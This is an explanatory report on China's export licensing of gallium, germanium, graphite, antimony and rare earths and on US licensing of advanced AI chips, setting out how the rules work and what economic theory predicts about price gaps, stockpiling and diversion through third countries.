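# Export licensing of controlled minerals and AI chips: effects on prices, stockpiling and diversion

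## How export licensing works, and the mineral and chip regimes compared here

Export licensing requires a government's permission before certain goods can leave the country. An export licence allows a seller to ship a listed good to a named buyer, usually in a stated quantity and for a stated use. Most of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Gallium goes into phone chargers and radar, and a processor that runs a chatbot can also run a weapons simulation. Licensing lets a government allow sales to most customers while blocking sales to a few, and tighten or loosen supply later without passing a new law.

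China mines or refines most of the world's supply of several minor metals and of the rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements. Since 2023 it has required licences to export a growing list of them. The United States has required export licences since October 2022 for the most advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The two governments have tightened their controls partly in response to each other, and a trade truce has suspended some of those controls since November 2025.

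Economists look for the effects of licensing in prices, stocks and trade routes. A price gap is the difference between a good's price inside the permitted market and its price outside. Stockpiling means buying more than current use requires because supply may stop or prices may rise. Diversion occurs when a controlled good reaches a user or country that the licence did not allow. It often involves transshipment, the routing of goods through a third country, which is ordinary commerce unless the final destination is prohibited. Whether diversion is profitable depends on the price gap and the risk of seizure. The break-even loss rate is the share of diverted shipments that authorities could seize before diversion stopped being profitable, ignoring other costs and penalties.

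Much of the evidence on minerals comes from customs records. Dividing customs value by quantity gives a unit value, which averages over all contracts and can differ from the market price of the day. Researchers can also check the records using mirror statistics, which compare the exports one country records with the imports its partners record.

### One shipment, from control list to penalty

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai wants to buy H200 chips from Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the world's AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, handles the licensing. The seller first checks BIS's control list, which defines data-centre chips by performance, not by name. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the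 numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both score about 15,800, although the H200 has more and faster memory. Analysts often convert mixed quantities of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

The exporter next applies for the licence and submits an end-use declaration, a signed statement of who will use the good and for what. The licence depends on this declaration, which is long for an H200 going to China. Under the rule BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, the exporter certifies that the chip stays below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The exporter also certifies that the sale will not make any American customer wait longer, and that the order will not take factory capacity away from equally or more advanced chips for American users. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may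 not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.

The exporter must also vouch for the Shanghai company, which has to screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot rent the chips remotely. The application describes this screening and the physical security of the site. The exporter must name any remote users located in, or with parent companies in, China or any of seven other listed places, including Russia, Iran and Macau. Before the chips leave, an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample of its own choosing to confirm that they perform as the application describes.

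BIS and other agencies then review the application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they start with no such leaning. Chinese buyers of the H200 faced a presumption of denial until January 2026, when case-by-case review replaced it. BIS expects the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when they have a real chance. A low number of refusals can therefore mean that exporters never applied.

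The relaxation is narrow. A licence application would still face a presumption of denial if the same Shanghai company wanted its H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, or if a seller shipped the chips to Shanghai from a third country instead of from the United States.

After delivery, the buyer must still keep to the declared use, and BIS officers can ask to inspect the goods at their destination, though in China they need the Commerce Ministry's cooperation. Breaches bring fines. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, paid about $252 million in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). It had shipped about $126 million of machines to Korea for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need special licences. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the most the law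 allowed. Robert Bosch, which reported its own violations, paid about $36 million, half the value of its $72 million in shipments to the Chinese firm Huawei.

A declaration can hide the real buyer, as a 2025 case shows. Employees at the Chinese subsidiary of Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, sold $45 million of hardware, software and technology to a military university under the name "Central South CAD Center". Some of the equipment was on the university's campus. Cadence accepted a $95 million penalty from BIS.

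A Chinese exporter of rare-earth magnets goes through much the same steps. It checks the product against the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's dual-use list, files the contract and a statement from the foreign end user, and shows the licence at customs. The ministry has 45 working days to decide once it accepts an application. The foreign buyer agrees not to change how the goods are used or pass them on without the ministry's consent.

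### Bans, quotas, licences and tiers

A ban prohibits exports, although officials often leave themselves an exception. Under China's 2024 ban, gallium exports to the United States were "not to be permitted in principle", according to China Daily's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025). A quota sets a quantity, and the goods can move once an exporter or importer holds a share of it. A case-by-case licence sets no quantity in advance. Officials use their judgement on each application, so the buyer cannot be sure how much will arrive or when.

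A general licence removes most of that uncertainty for the customers who get one, because it lasts longer and covers repeated shipments to an approved customer. In China an ordinary licence covers one shipment to one end user and lasts up to a year, while a general licence can last three. The United States has a similar arrangement, the validated end-user scheme, which lets approved foreign sites receive controlled goods without separate applications. BIS can withdraw this approval quickly. In August 2025 it removed the foreign-owned chip factories in China from the scheme and gave them 120 days to obtain ordinary licences. Rules can also combine these forms. The H200 rule, for example, uses both case-by-case review and a quota, the 50% ceiling.

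Tiered licensing sorts destinations or buyers into classes, or tiers, and treats each class differently, from free access through case-by-case review to refusal. The tiers can depend on ownership as well as geography. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), current US rules allow an American-owned data centre in Malaysia to receive advanced chips without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports, but require a licence for a Malaysian-owned one.

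Sorting buyers by ownership is harder than sorting them by name, because a barred company can buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS adopted an Affiliates Rule that applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign firm at least 50% owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November as part of the truce and has since extended the suspension to January 2027, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. China included the same 50% test in its October 2025 rare-earth rules and suspended them too.

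### China's mineral controls

Gallium and germanium are used in specialised semiconductors, and germanium is also used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. Graphite forms the negative electrode of lithium-ion batteries, and antimony is used in flame retardants, lead-acid batteries and ammunition. China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The Survey also ranked China as the leading producer of germanium metal but did not give its share.

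Dysprosium and terbium are the most commercially important rare earths because they keep the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles working at high temperatures. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth refining above 90%. *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, puts it at about 70%, which is closer to the usual estimates of China's share of mining.

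| In force from | Goods | What China required | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | Gallium and germanium items | Licence for export to any country | In force |
| 1 December 2023 | Specified graphite items | Licence for export to any country | In force |
| 15 September 2024 | Antimony items | Licence for export to any country | In force |
| 3 December 2024 (Announcement 46, clause 1) | All dual-use items | No exports to US military users or for military purposes | In force |
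| 3 December 2024 (Announcement 46, clause 2) | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials; graphite | No exports to the US in principle; stricter checks on graphite for the US | Suspended from 9 November 2025; renewed on 24 November 2026 to 27 January 2027 |
| 4 April 2025 (Announcement 18) | Seven rare earths | Licence for export to any country | In force |
| Announced 9 October 2025 (Announcements 55–58, 61, 62) | Five more rare earths, foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths, related technology, some battery and superhard materials | Licence | Suspended from 7 November 2025; renewed on 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 |

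The licensing requirements of August 2023, December 2023, September 2024 and April 2025 have never lapsed. A Chinese company still needs a licence to sell gallium to a German or an American customer, as it did before the truce. China suspended only the October 2025 package and its near-total ban on exporting certain minerals to the United States. The ban on supplying American military users stayed in force throughout.

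Announcement 72, China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025), suspends only the second clause of the December 2024 notice. Announcement 70, the ministry's joint notice with the customs administration, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), lists the six October notices by number but does not include the April notice on seven rare earths.

Press reports have been less careful. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, opened its story on the November renewal as if Beijing were lifting its controls on gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers altogether, and specified the second clause only further down. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), described the April and October 2025 rare-earth controls together and then reported that "the measures" had been paused. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund,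 a think tank, correctly told VOA (2026) that the pause applies to restrictions specific to the United States and that general licensing remains.

Graphite is particularly confusing because three measures apply to it. The licensing requirement of December 2023 remains in force. The stricter checks on shipments to the United States are suspended until 27 January, and a separate October 2025 control on synthetic graphite anode materials is suspended until 10 January. CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) lists the October control among the six notices.

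The measures also differed in how much notice buyers received. China announced the gallium and germanium controls about four weeks before they took effect, the graphite controls six weeks before and the antimony controls a month before, so buyers had time to place early orders. The April 2025 notice, which covered samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, took effect the day it was published. Sopcisak (2025) pointed out in *China Imposes Export Controls on Medium and Heavy Rare Earth Materials* that it applied to oxides, alloys, compounds and mixtures as well as the metals.

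The October 2025 package went furthest, because it reached companies outside China. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部公告2025第61号* (Announcement 61, 2025) would have required a foreign manufacturer to get a Chinese licence to export a listed product from its own country to a third one if Chinese rare-earth materials made up 0.1% or more of the product's value. Listed goods made abroad with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology would also have needed a licence. The ministry would in principle have refused applications for military users and examined those for advanced chip production separately. The United States had long claimed a similar reach over foreign-made semiconductors. China suspended the package on 7 November 2025, before the rules on foreign-made goods took effect, so their effects cannot be measured from trade data.

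The White House announced in November 2025 that, as part of the truce, China would issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American end users and their suppliers, Exame reports. Such licences make supply more predictable, but the ministry keeps its power to refuse.

### US chip controls

AI developers use thousands of chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 or AMD's MI325X to train models and run them for customers. The supply of these chips is at least as concentrated as that of most controlled minerals, though at a different stage. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them, and three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory they need.

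| Date | Measure | What it required | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First advanced-chip rule | Licence for the most powerful chips to China | Amended by later rules |
| 17 October 2023 | Revised chip rule | New performance tests; licences for more than 40 countries and for Chinese-owned firms elsewhere | In force, as amended |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule | Worldwide licensing in three tiers | Never enforced; BIS announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025 and removed it on 19 November 2026 |
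| April 2025 | H20 requirement | Licence for Nvidia's China-market chip | Government agreed in July 2025 to grant licences |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case review for China, with conditions | In force |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies; licences for five more countries | In force; comments open to 19 January 2027 |

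The first rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that kept most of the computing power but had slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and adopted one based on performance density, or computing power relative to chip area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that BIS did so because it had seen Chinese entities using third countries to obtain restricted items.

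Nvidia redesigned its chip again to produce the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's TPP, just under the new limit, but faster memory, which suited it to running already trained models. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to obtain licences for the H20. BIS imposed this requirement by notifying the company directly instead of amending its published list. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. The government had changed its answer to applications but still required them, so calling this a "reversal" can mislead.

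The AI Diffusion rule was the most elaborate attempt to sort countries into tiers. Eighteen favoured countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have had nearly free access, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had none. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes a middle tier for everyone else, from India to Poland, with national caps on computing power. A middle-tier company could have exceeded the cap by gaining approved status, which would have allowed it more than six times the amount otherwise available to its whole country. Small orders would have had a separate allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or roughly 1,700 H100s.

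Exporters were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS told its officers not to enforce it, but the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The earlier chip controls stayed in force throughout, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains, so the withdrawal did not open the Chinese market.

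BIS shifted its focus from where chips are to who uses them in its November 2026 rule. Before the rule, a Chinese company barred from importing a chip could still rent one in Malaysia over the internet. The rule applies worldwide, and exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives access to more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals the power of about 750 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several sites.

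Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator will not supply this information, BIS presumes the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The duty can also arise long after delivery, when a data centre that began with local customers takes on large Chinese ones. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing used solely for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, is exempt if the parties file a report.

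The same rule introduced licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. BIS had cleared the Emirati government and certain companies in July 2026 to receive AI chips without a licence, so the requirements there vary by buyer.

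How far the new rule changes the law is disputed. BIS maintains that the older control on chips "for an entity" from China always covered a foreign data centre if a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that read that control differently to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". Some cloud contracts that the parties treated as lawful before November 2026 were diversion if BIS is right, but a legal substitute for chips that Chinese firms could not import if the narrower reading holds.

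## Economic theory: why licensing creates price gaps, hoarding and diversion

Export licensing works much like a quota of uncertain size. The licences that officials grant in a year together cap legal exports, and if that cap is below demand, the price abroad rises. Uncertainty about the cap also affects prices and gives buyers a reason to hoard.

### The price gap in round numbers

Suppose a country exports a metal at $100 a kilogram, and foreign buyers take 1,000 tonnes a year at that price. For every $1 the price rises, they buy 5 tonnes less. The government then licenses only 800 tonnes a year for export. Buyers bid the price up by $40, the rise needed to cut their purchases by 200 tonnes. The metal now costs $140 abroad and $100 in the exporting country, a price gap of $40.

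The size of the gap depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. In the example, elasticity starts at 0.5, because a $1 (1%) price rise cuts purchases by 5 tonnes in 1,000 (0.5%). Dividing the percentage cut in supply by the elasticity gives the approximate price rise, here 20% divided by 0.5, or 40%. If demand were half as elastic, the gap would double.

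| Elasticity at the starting price | Price abroad if demand is a straight line | Price abroad if the elasticity stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $125 |
| 0.5 | $140 | $156 |
| 0.25 | $180 | $244 |
| 0.1 | $300 | $931 |

The two price columns differ because each lost tonne adds the same amount to the price on a linear demand curve, while on a constant-elasticity curve each adds more than the one before. At an elasticity of 0.1, the constant-elasticity estimate is three times the linear one, so forecasts of how a deep cut would affect prices deserve caution.

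Values that low are realistic for some minerals. *Global implications of export controls on rare earths* (Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank, sets the short-run elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs at 0.10. This measures how readily firms replace one input with others, and is close but not identical to the elasticity of demand. Rare earths make up only about 0.03% of spending in the study's model of the US economy. A carmaker will pay several times the usual price for such a small item before it stops a production line.

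The price inside the exporting country usually changes too. *Economics of Export Restrictions as Applied to Industrial Raw Materials* (Fung and Korinek, 2013) models a mineral with one producer in the exporting country and one in the importing country. Each producer chooses its output in response to the other's. If P is the price in the exporting country, P* the price abroad and t an export tax per unit, then P* = P + t. A higher tax raises P* because less metal arrives abroad, and lowers P because the exporter tries to sell more at home. If the unsold metal in the example pushed the domestic price down to $90, the gap would widen to $50 even though foreign buyers paid no more than before.

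Domestic prices can fall especially far for by-products. Refiners recover gallium while making alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and they will keep making alumina even when gallium becomes cheap. Fung and Korinek describe the same problem with molybdenum from copper mines. If a government restricts molybdenum exports, the mines keep producing copper and the molybdenum probably piles up.

In their model, a quota has the same effect on prices and output as a tax that cuts exports by the same amount, but only while demand stays the same. Suppose foreign buyers in the example want 100 tonnes more at every price. Under a $40 tax, they would import 900 tonnes and still pay $140. Under a quota of 800 tonnes, they would bid the price up to $160. A licensing office that keeps approving last year's quantity therefore makes its restriction tighter whenever demand grows.

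Uncertainty about the limit can raise the average price further. Suppose officials are equally likely to approve 700 or 900 tonnes. With straight-line demand, the price will be $160 or $120, which averages $140, the same as under a fixed limit of 800 tonnes. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, losing 100 tonnes raises the price by more than gaining 100 tonnes lowers it. The price will be $204 or $123, which averages about $164, compared with $156 under the fixed limit.

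A licence is also issued for a specific buyer, so a shortage can affect some buyers more than others. One manufacturer may receive its full order at an old contract price of $100 while a competitor willing to pay $400 receives nothing. An average of reported deals would leave out the competitor because it did not buy.

### Who collects the gain

Foreign buyers in the original example pay an extra $40 per kilogram on 800,000 kilograms, or $32 million a year, which economists call the quota rent. The buyers also lose about $4 million of benefit from the metal they no longer buy, and nobody collects that amount.

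Fung and Korinek explain that who collects the rent depends on how the government allocates the right to export. If it auctions the licences, exporters will bid up to $40 a kilogram and the treasury collects nearly all of the rent. If it allocates them by past exports, established exporters keep the rent. A state-owned exporter collects it on the government's behalf. A private exporter with no competitors can raise its export price and keep all of the rent. Where a few exporters used to undercut one another, a quota may make it easier for them to stop.

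The foreign buyer can also capture the gain. If its contract fixes the price at $100, a licence gives it metal worth $140, which it can use or resell. A middleman who buys at $100 and sells to the final user at $140 makes the same $40. Because the middleman adds the mark-up after the border, the customs unit value is still about $100, and a researcher using only customs data would find no price gap.

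Producers in other countries sell at the higher price without needing a licence, so they gain as well. Fung and Korinek find that an export restriction moves profit from the exporting country's mining firms to their foreign rivals, while its manufacturers benefit from cheaper metal. The country as a whole can still gain. Aguilar and colleagues simulate a partial Chinese restriction on rare earths and find that China's output, measured as value added, rises in the short run because China captures part of the rent from the scarcity it creates.

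### Two tiers and a reason to resell

Tiered licensing splits the foreign market. Suppose buyers in country A receive licences freely and pay $100 a kilogram, while the exporting government refuses licences to buyers in country B, who bid up the price of the little they can find to $250. A company in A can make $150 a kilogram by reselling to B if it persuades the licensing office that it will use the metal itself.

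Resale lowers the price in B by adding to the supply there. If A's licences cover only a limited quantity, resale also raises the price in A by leaving less metal for A's own users. Resellers who can obtain enough metal will continue until the price gap just covers the cost of diverting one more kilogram, including the risk of getting caught. If that cost is $60, the price in B settles near $160.

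The remaining gap is therefore a better guide to the cost of diversion than to its volume. A narrow gap may mean that smugglers supply B cheaply and in bulk, or that buyers in B have found a substitute and no longer want much of the metal. A wide gap may mean that enforcement works, but it also gives resellers more reason to divert the metal. Researchers need evidence on quantities as well as prices to tell these cases apart.

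Licensing systems that sort countries into more tiers create more price gaps. If the United States had enforced the AI Diffusion rule, companies in the capped countries would have had a reason to buy chips through the favoured countries, and companies in the excluded countries would have had a reason to buy from both groups.

### The break-even loss rate

A diverter can afford to lose some shipments. Suppose a trader buys 100 kilograms in A for $10,000 and authorities seize 60 of them. The other 40, sold in B at $250, bring in $10,000, so the trader breaks even at a loss rate of 60%. In general, if s is the price at the source and d the price at the destination:

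Break-even loss rate = 1 − s/d

With a source price of $100, the rate is 20% when the destination price is $125 and 80% when it is $500. The formula needs only these two prices, so it is useful where nobody can observe the smuggling. It gives an upper limit because it leaves out freight, bribes, false paperwork and fines.

Let h be the handling cost of each unit shipped and F the penalty for each unit seized. The sales that get through must pay for all the goods, all the handling and the penalties, so (1 − L) × d = s + h + L × F, where L is the loss rate. Rearranged, this becomes:

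Break-even loss rate with costs = (d − s − h) / (d + F)

Handling costs of $30 a kilogram would reduce the rate in the example from 60% to 48%. Adding a fine of twice the cost of the goods, as in the Applied Materials case, would reduce it further, to about 27%. The fine in this example would be $200 a kilogram.

For an established company, the largest penalty may be the loss of its legitimate business. If getting caught also cost it future profits worth $750 for each diverted kilogram, its break-even rate would fall to 10%. The rate would stay near 48% for a shell company, which has no legitimate business to lose and can close before it pays a fine. The same penalty can therefore deter established companies while shell companies set up for a few shipments continue to divert goods.

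Even a 10% seizure rate is hard for a customs service to achieve. If officers open one shipment in 20 and recognise half of the diverted goods they look at, they seize 2.5% of diverted goods. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed $4,550 a kilogram, more than 45 times what the metal cost, to deter the trader. Governments can also make diversion less attractive by raising handling costs, for example by checking distributors so that traders need longer and more expensive routes. Licensing more sales to the destination can lower the price there, but it gives the refused buyers some of what the control was meant to deny them.

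Many cases come to light only after delivery, when the seller has already received the full $250 and authorities can punish the seller but not recover the goods. With the same costs and a $200 fine, diversion would stay profitable until the chance of punishment reached 60%, compared with 27% when officers seize the goods on the way. Courts can narrow this gap by confiscating the proceeds. All these figures assume that traders care only about average profit, and people who fear prison will stop at a lower chance of punishment.

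### How legal trade hides smuggling

*A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (Bhagwati and Hansen, 1973) laid the foundation for the economic study of smuggling. In its model, smugglers avoid a trade tax but bear a real cost, such as a longer journey. If smuggling is cheaper than paying the tax, it replaces legal trade entirely. If smuggling becomes more expensive as it grows, it can coexist with legal trade, but exporters then only break even on legal sales.

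Companies in Indonesia kept exporting rubber legally while they also smuggled it, even though rubber cost more inside the country than a legal export sale would return after tax. Pitt (1979), in *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia*, calculated that the gap averaged almost 37% between 1955 and 1964. Around the end of 1961, rubber cost nearly twice what a legal sale would return.

Pitt's explanation is that legal exports provided cover for smuggling. Much of the smuggling took place in daylight at ordinary ports, where traders understated the weight or grade of a cargo or left part of it off the invoice, sometimes with the help of customs officers. A firm that bought a lot of rubber and declared almost no exports would have attracted attention. In Pitt's model, the quantity a firm can smuggle successfully depends on both how much it trades legally and how much it tries to smuggle.

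A firm can lose money on every legal sale and still stay in business if it also smuggles. Suppose rubber sells for $100 abroad and the export tax is $40, so a legal sale returns $60. A firm that declares half its rubber and smuggles the rest without losses receives an average of $80 per unit. Competition pushes the price it pays growers up to about $80, so it loses about $20 on each declared unit and earns about $20 on each smuggled one. This mechanism need not explain the whole Indonesian gap, because smugglers also earned foreign currency that they could sell at a premium on the black market.

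In Pitt's extension of the model to quotas, traders use the whole quota, because legal trade is the cheapest route, and smuggle beyond it. Licensing seems likely to produce the same pattern, because a distributor with a large approved business can hide a few diverted pallets more easily than a newcomer can. Granting more licences then narrows the price gap that makes diversion profitable but gives diverters more legal trade to hide behind, and theory alone cannot show which effect is larger.

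These economists also asked whether smuggling makes a country better or worse off. Bhagwati and Hansen found that smuggling can do harm even when it evades a harmful tax. Pitt showed that it can help even while legal trade continues. Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, whose model fits evidence on American cigarette smuggling from 1975 to 1982, found that stricter enforcement could reduce welfare. Welfare here means the goods people can consume, but a government that restricts gallium or chips to keep them from a foreign military is willing to give up some consumption, so it cannot decide from these results whether to enforce the rules.

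### When storing pays

A buyer who fears a refusal can buy early. Storing another unit pays when:

Expected future price > today's price + storage + interest + loss of value

The expected price must include the chance of a cut-off. Suppose a metal costs $100 today. Over the next year there is a 20% chance that licences stop and the price reaches $300, and an 80% chance that it stays at $100. The expected price is $140. If storage costs $5, interest $8 and deterioration $2, buying the metal now and holding it for a year costs $115, so the buyer should store it. The buyer would break even if the chance of a cut-off were 7.5%.

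For a manufacturer, the relevant value is often what it would lose by running out. If a missing kilogram would cost a factory $2,000 in lost production, even a cut-off risk of less than 1% justifies storing it. Goods that lose value quickly are harder to stockpile. If the product in the example were a computer chip that lost 30% of its value in a year, it would cost $143 to buy and hold, more than the expected $140.

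Stocks ease a shortage only until they run out. Deaton and Laroque (1992), in *On the Behaviour of Commodity Prices*, applied storage theory to 13 commodities and stressed that the market as a whole cannot hold negative stocks. Traders can store metal for next year, but they cannot borrow it from next year's production. Once stocks are gone, only a higher price can bring demand down to supply, which helps explain why commodity prices have long quiet periods and rare, sharp jumps.

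Companies also have less reason to store a metal if they think the government might cap prices in an emergency, a problem Wright and Williams (1982) studied in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions*. Suppose buyers in the example expect a cap of $150. The expected price falls to $110, less than the $115 cost of buying and holding the metal, so a company no longer has a reason to store it for resale. Wright and Williams argue that public stocks can make up for much of the harm. A government that might seize or ration private stocks during a cut-off would discourage storage in the same way.

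An announced start date makes early buying especially attractive. Suppose a government announces that licensing will begin in 30 days, and buyers expect a metal's price to rise from $100 to $140 a kilogram. Holding a kilogram for a month costs little more than $1, so anyone who can still buy at $100 saves nearly $39. The price jumps on the day of the announcement if sellers react at once, but if they have promised to deliver at old prices, orders surge.

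Customs data can mislead researchers after such a surge. A factory that uses 10 tonnes a month might import 30 tonnes before the start date and none in the next two months. Its average imports and production would not have changed, but a researcher looking at the monthly figures could conclude that licensing had stopped the trade. Comparing imports over a longer period that includes the notice period avoids this mistake.

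American shoppers hoarded rice after India banned rice exports in late 2007. Hansman, Hong and colleagues examined supermarket records from 2007 to 2009 in *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* (2023). World rice prices rose from an average of $332 a tonne in 2007 to a peak of about $1,000 in spring 2008, but for months American shops barely changed their prices. Between 19 April and 10 May, the average store sold more than 11,000 ounces of rice a week, compared with just under 8,000 in other weeks. Shop prices rose only afterwards, to an average of 35% above their earlier level.

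Shoppers bought the most extra rice in the shops where prices later rose most, and chose more of the products whose prices later rose most. This suggests that some were speculating, or buying before a price rise they expected. Others were buying as a precaution in case prices rose. To compare the two motives, Hansman and colleagues used ordinary sales promotions to estimate how strongly households respond to a price rise they know is coming. They then calculated the price rises that would explain the hoarding if speculation were the only motive, and compared them with the actual rises. If shoppers had only speculated, and had predicted prices accurately, the slope between the two would have been 1. It was just over 0.1, so they concluded that precaution was the larger motive, although measurement errors may make speculation look less important than it was.

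Unlike households, industrial buyers of metals have contracts, warehouses and staff who follow prices, so they may speculate more. The finding still matters for licensing, because a general licence that removes the fear of refusal should reduce precautionary stocks even if the price does not change.

### How hoarding spreads

When one buyer stockpiles as a precaution, the shortage gets worse for the others. In the first example, users had 800 licensed tonnes and paid $140. If some of them store 50 tonnes, only 750 remain for current use and the price rises to $150. Other buyers may take the increase as a sign that the shortage will get worse and add to their own stocks. When the fear passes and the owners use the 50 tonnes, the price temporarily falls to $130.

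In a food crisis, a country that restricts exports keeps food cheaper at home but makes it more expensive elsewhere, which pushes other exporters to do the same. Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium, where nobody gets a better view and anyone still sitting gets a worse one. In their model, if every country lets only half of a change in the world price reach its own consumers, a bad harvest raises the world price twice as much as it otherwise would.

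Martin and Anderson estimate that such policies, including export restrictions and lower import tariffs, caused about 45% of the rise in the world rice price in 2006–08 and 30% of the rise in the wheat price. They use a deliberately rough method, assuming that farmers could not increase output in time and that demand responds equally to price in every country.

Giordani, Rocha and Ruta (2016), in *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy*, used monthly records of trade measures covering 77 countries and 33 food products from 2008 to 2011. Governments were more likely to restrict exports of a food, or ease imports of it, when such measures already covered a larger share of world trade in that food. Each percentage point increase in that share was associated with a 1.1% to 2.8% rise in the international price of staple foods.

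India's tax on chromite exports, introduced in March 2007, is a partial parallel from the minerals trade. Chromite is an ore used in making stainless steel. Fung and Korinek report that China's chromite imports from India fell by 59% between 2006 and 2008, its imports from South Africa rose by 200%, and the average value of its chromite imports rose from $171 to $397 a tonne. High demand also contributed to the increase in value. South Africa also considered restricting exports, because it worried that its own processing industry would lose out, but decided against it.

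Fung and Korinek warn against applying the food results directly to minerals. Farmers cannot plant more once the season has passed, while many mines can raise output somewhat. Governments usually restrict food exports after a price surge, but they sometimes restrict metals without one. Food exporters want to protect their own consumers from high prices, whereas China and the United States have restricted minerals and chips for security reasons and to gain bargaining power. Their controls can still lead to further controls, but more through retaliation than through rising prices.

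### What end-use declarations do

An end-use declaration screens buyers by making it riskier to lie. An honest company pays only for the paperwork, but a company buying for a refused user also risks punishment for a false statement, and the signed form makes the lie easier to prove. The declaration deters that company only if the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty exceeds the profit. In the earlier example, diversion earned $120 a kilogram after handling costs, so with a 10% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $1,200 a kilogram. Without later inspections, a declaration mostly stops people who are unwilling to lie.

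Paperwork can also screen out honest buyers. If an application costs $5,000 to prepare, it adds 50 cents a kilogram to the price of a 10-tonne order but $50 a kilogram to the price of a 100-kilogram order. Small manufacturers may instead buy from a distributor that holds a licence, which adds a company between the exporter and the final user and creates another opportunity for diversion.

The licensing ministry also learns from declarations which foreign factories use a metal, how much they need and what they make with it. It can use this information to catch implausible orders, such as one from a factory asking for three times its usual quantity, and to work out who would suffer most from a refusal. Aguilar and colleagues argue that a restriction gives China the most leverage if it lasts long enough to exhaust foreign stocks but ends before buyers have developed substitutes. Officials with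 detailed records of purchases and use could judge that timing much better than officials with only trade totals.

A ministry can prevent stockpiling by licensing only what a factory consumes, but this gives the factory a reason to overstate its needs. If buyers expect officials to approve 80% of each request, a company that needs 100 kilograms will ask for 125. It then receives everything it needs, while the records show that officials refused a fifth of its order. Approval rates and complaints about delays can therefore exaggerate a shortage.

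### Predictions that the evidence can test

No single test of the theory's predictions about minerals and chips is decisive, because freight, taxes, product quality and old contracts also create price differences, and trade can shift for reasons unrelated to export controls.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The price outside the permitted market rises above the price inside, most of all for goods that users cannot easily replace. | Both prices rise equally, or goods with good substitutes have the widest gaps. |
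| Exports surge between an announcement and its start date, then drop below normal. Controls that start without notice cause a drop but no surge. | Exports follow the same path with and without notice. |
| After a refusal, permitted countries import more of the good and export more of it to the refused destination. | Permitted countries import only what their own users need. |
| Diversion runs mainly through places and companies with a large legal trade in the good. | Most diverted goods pass through places with little legal trade. |
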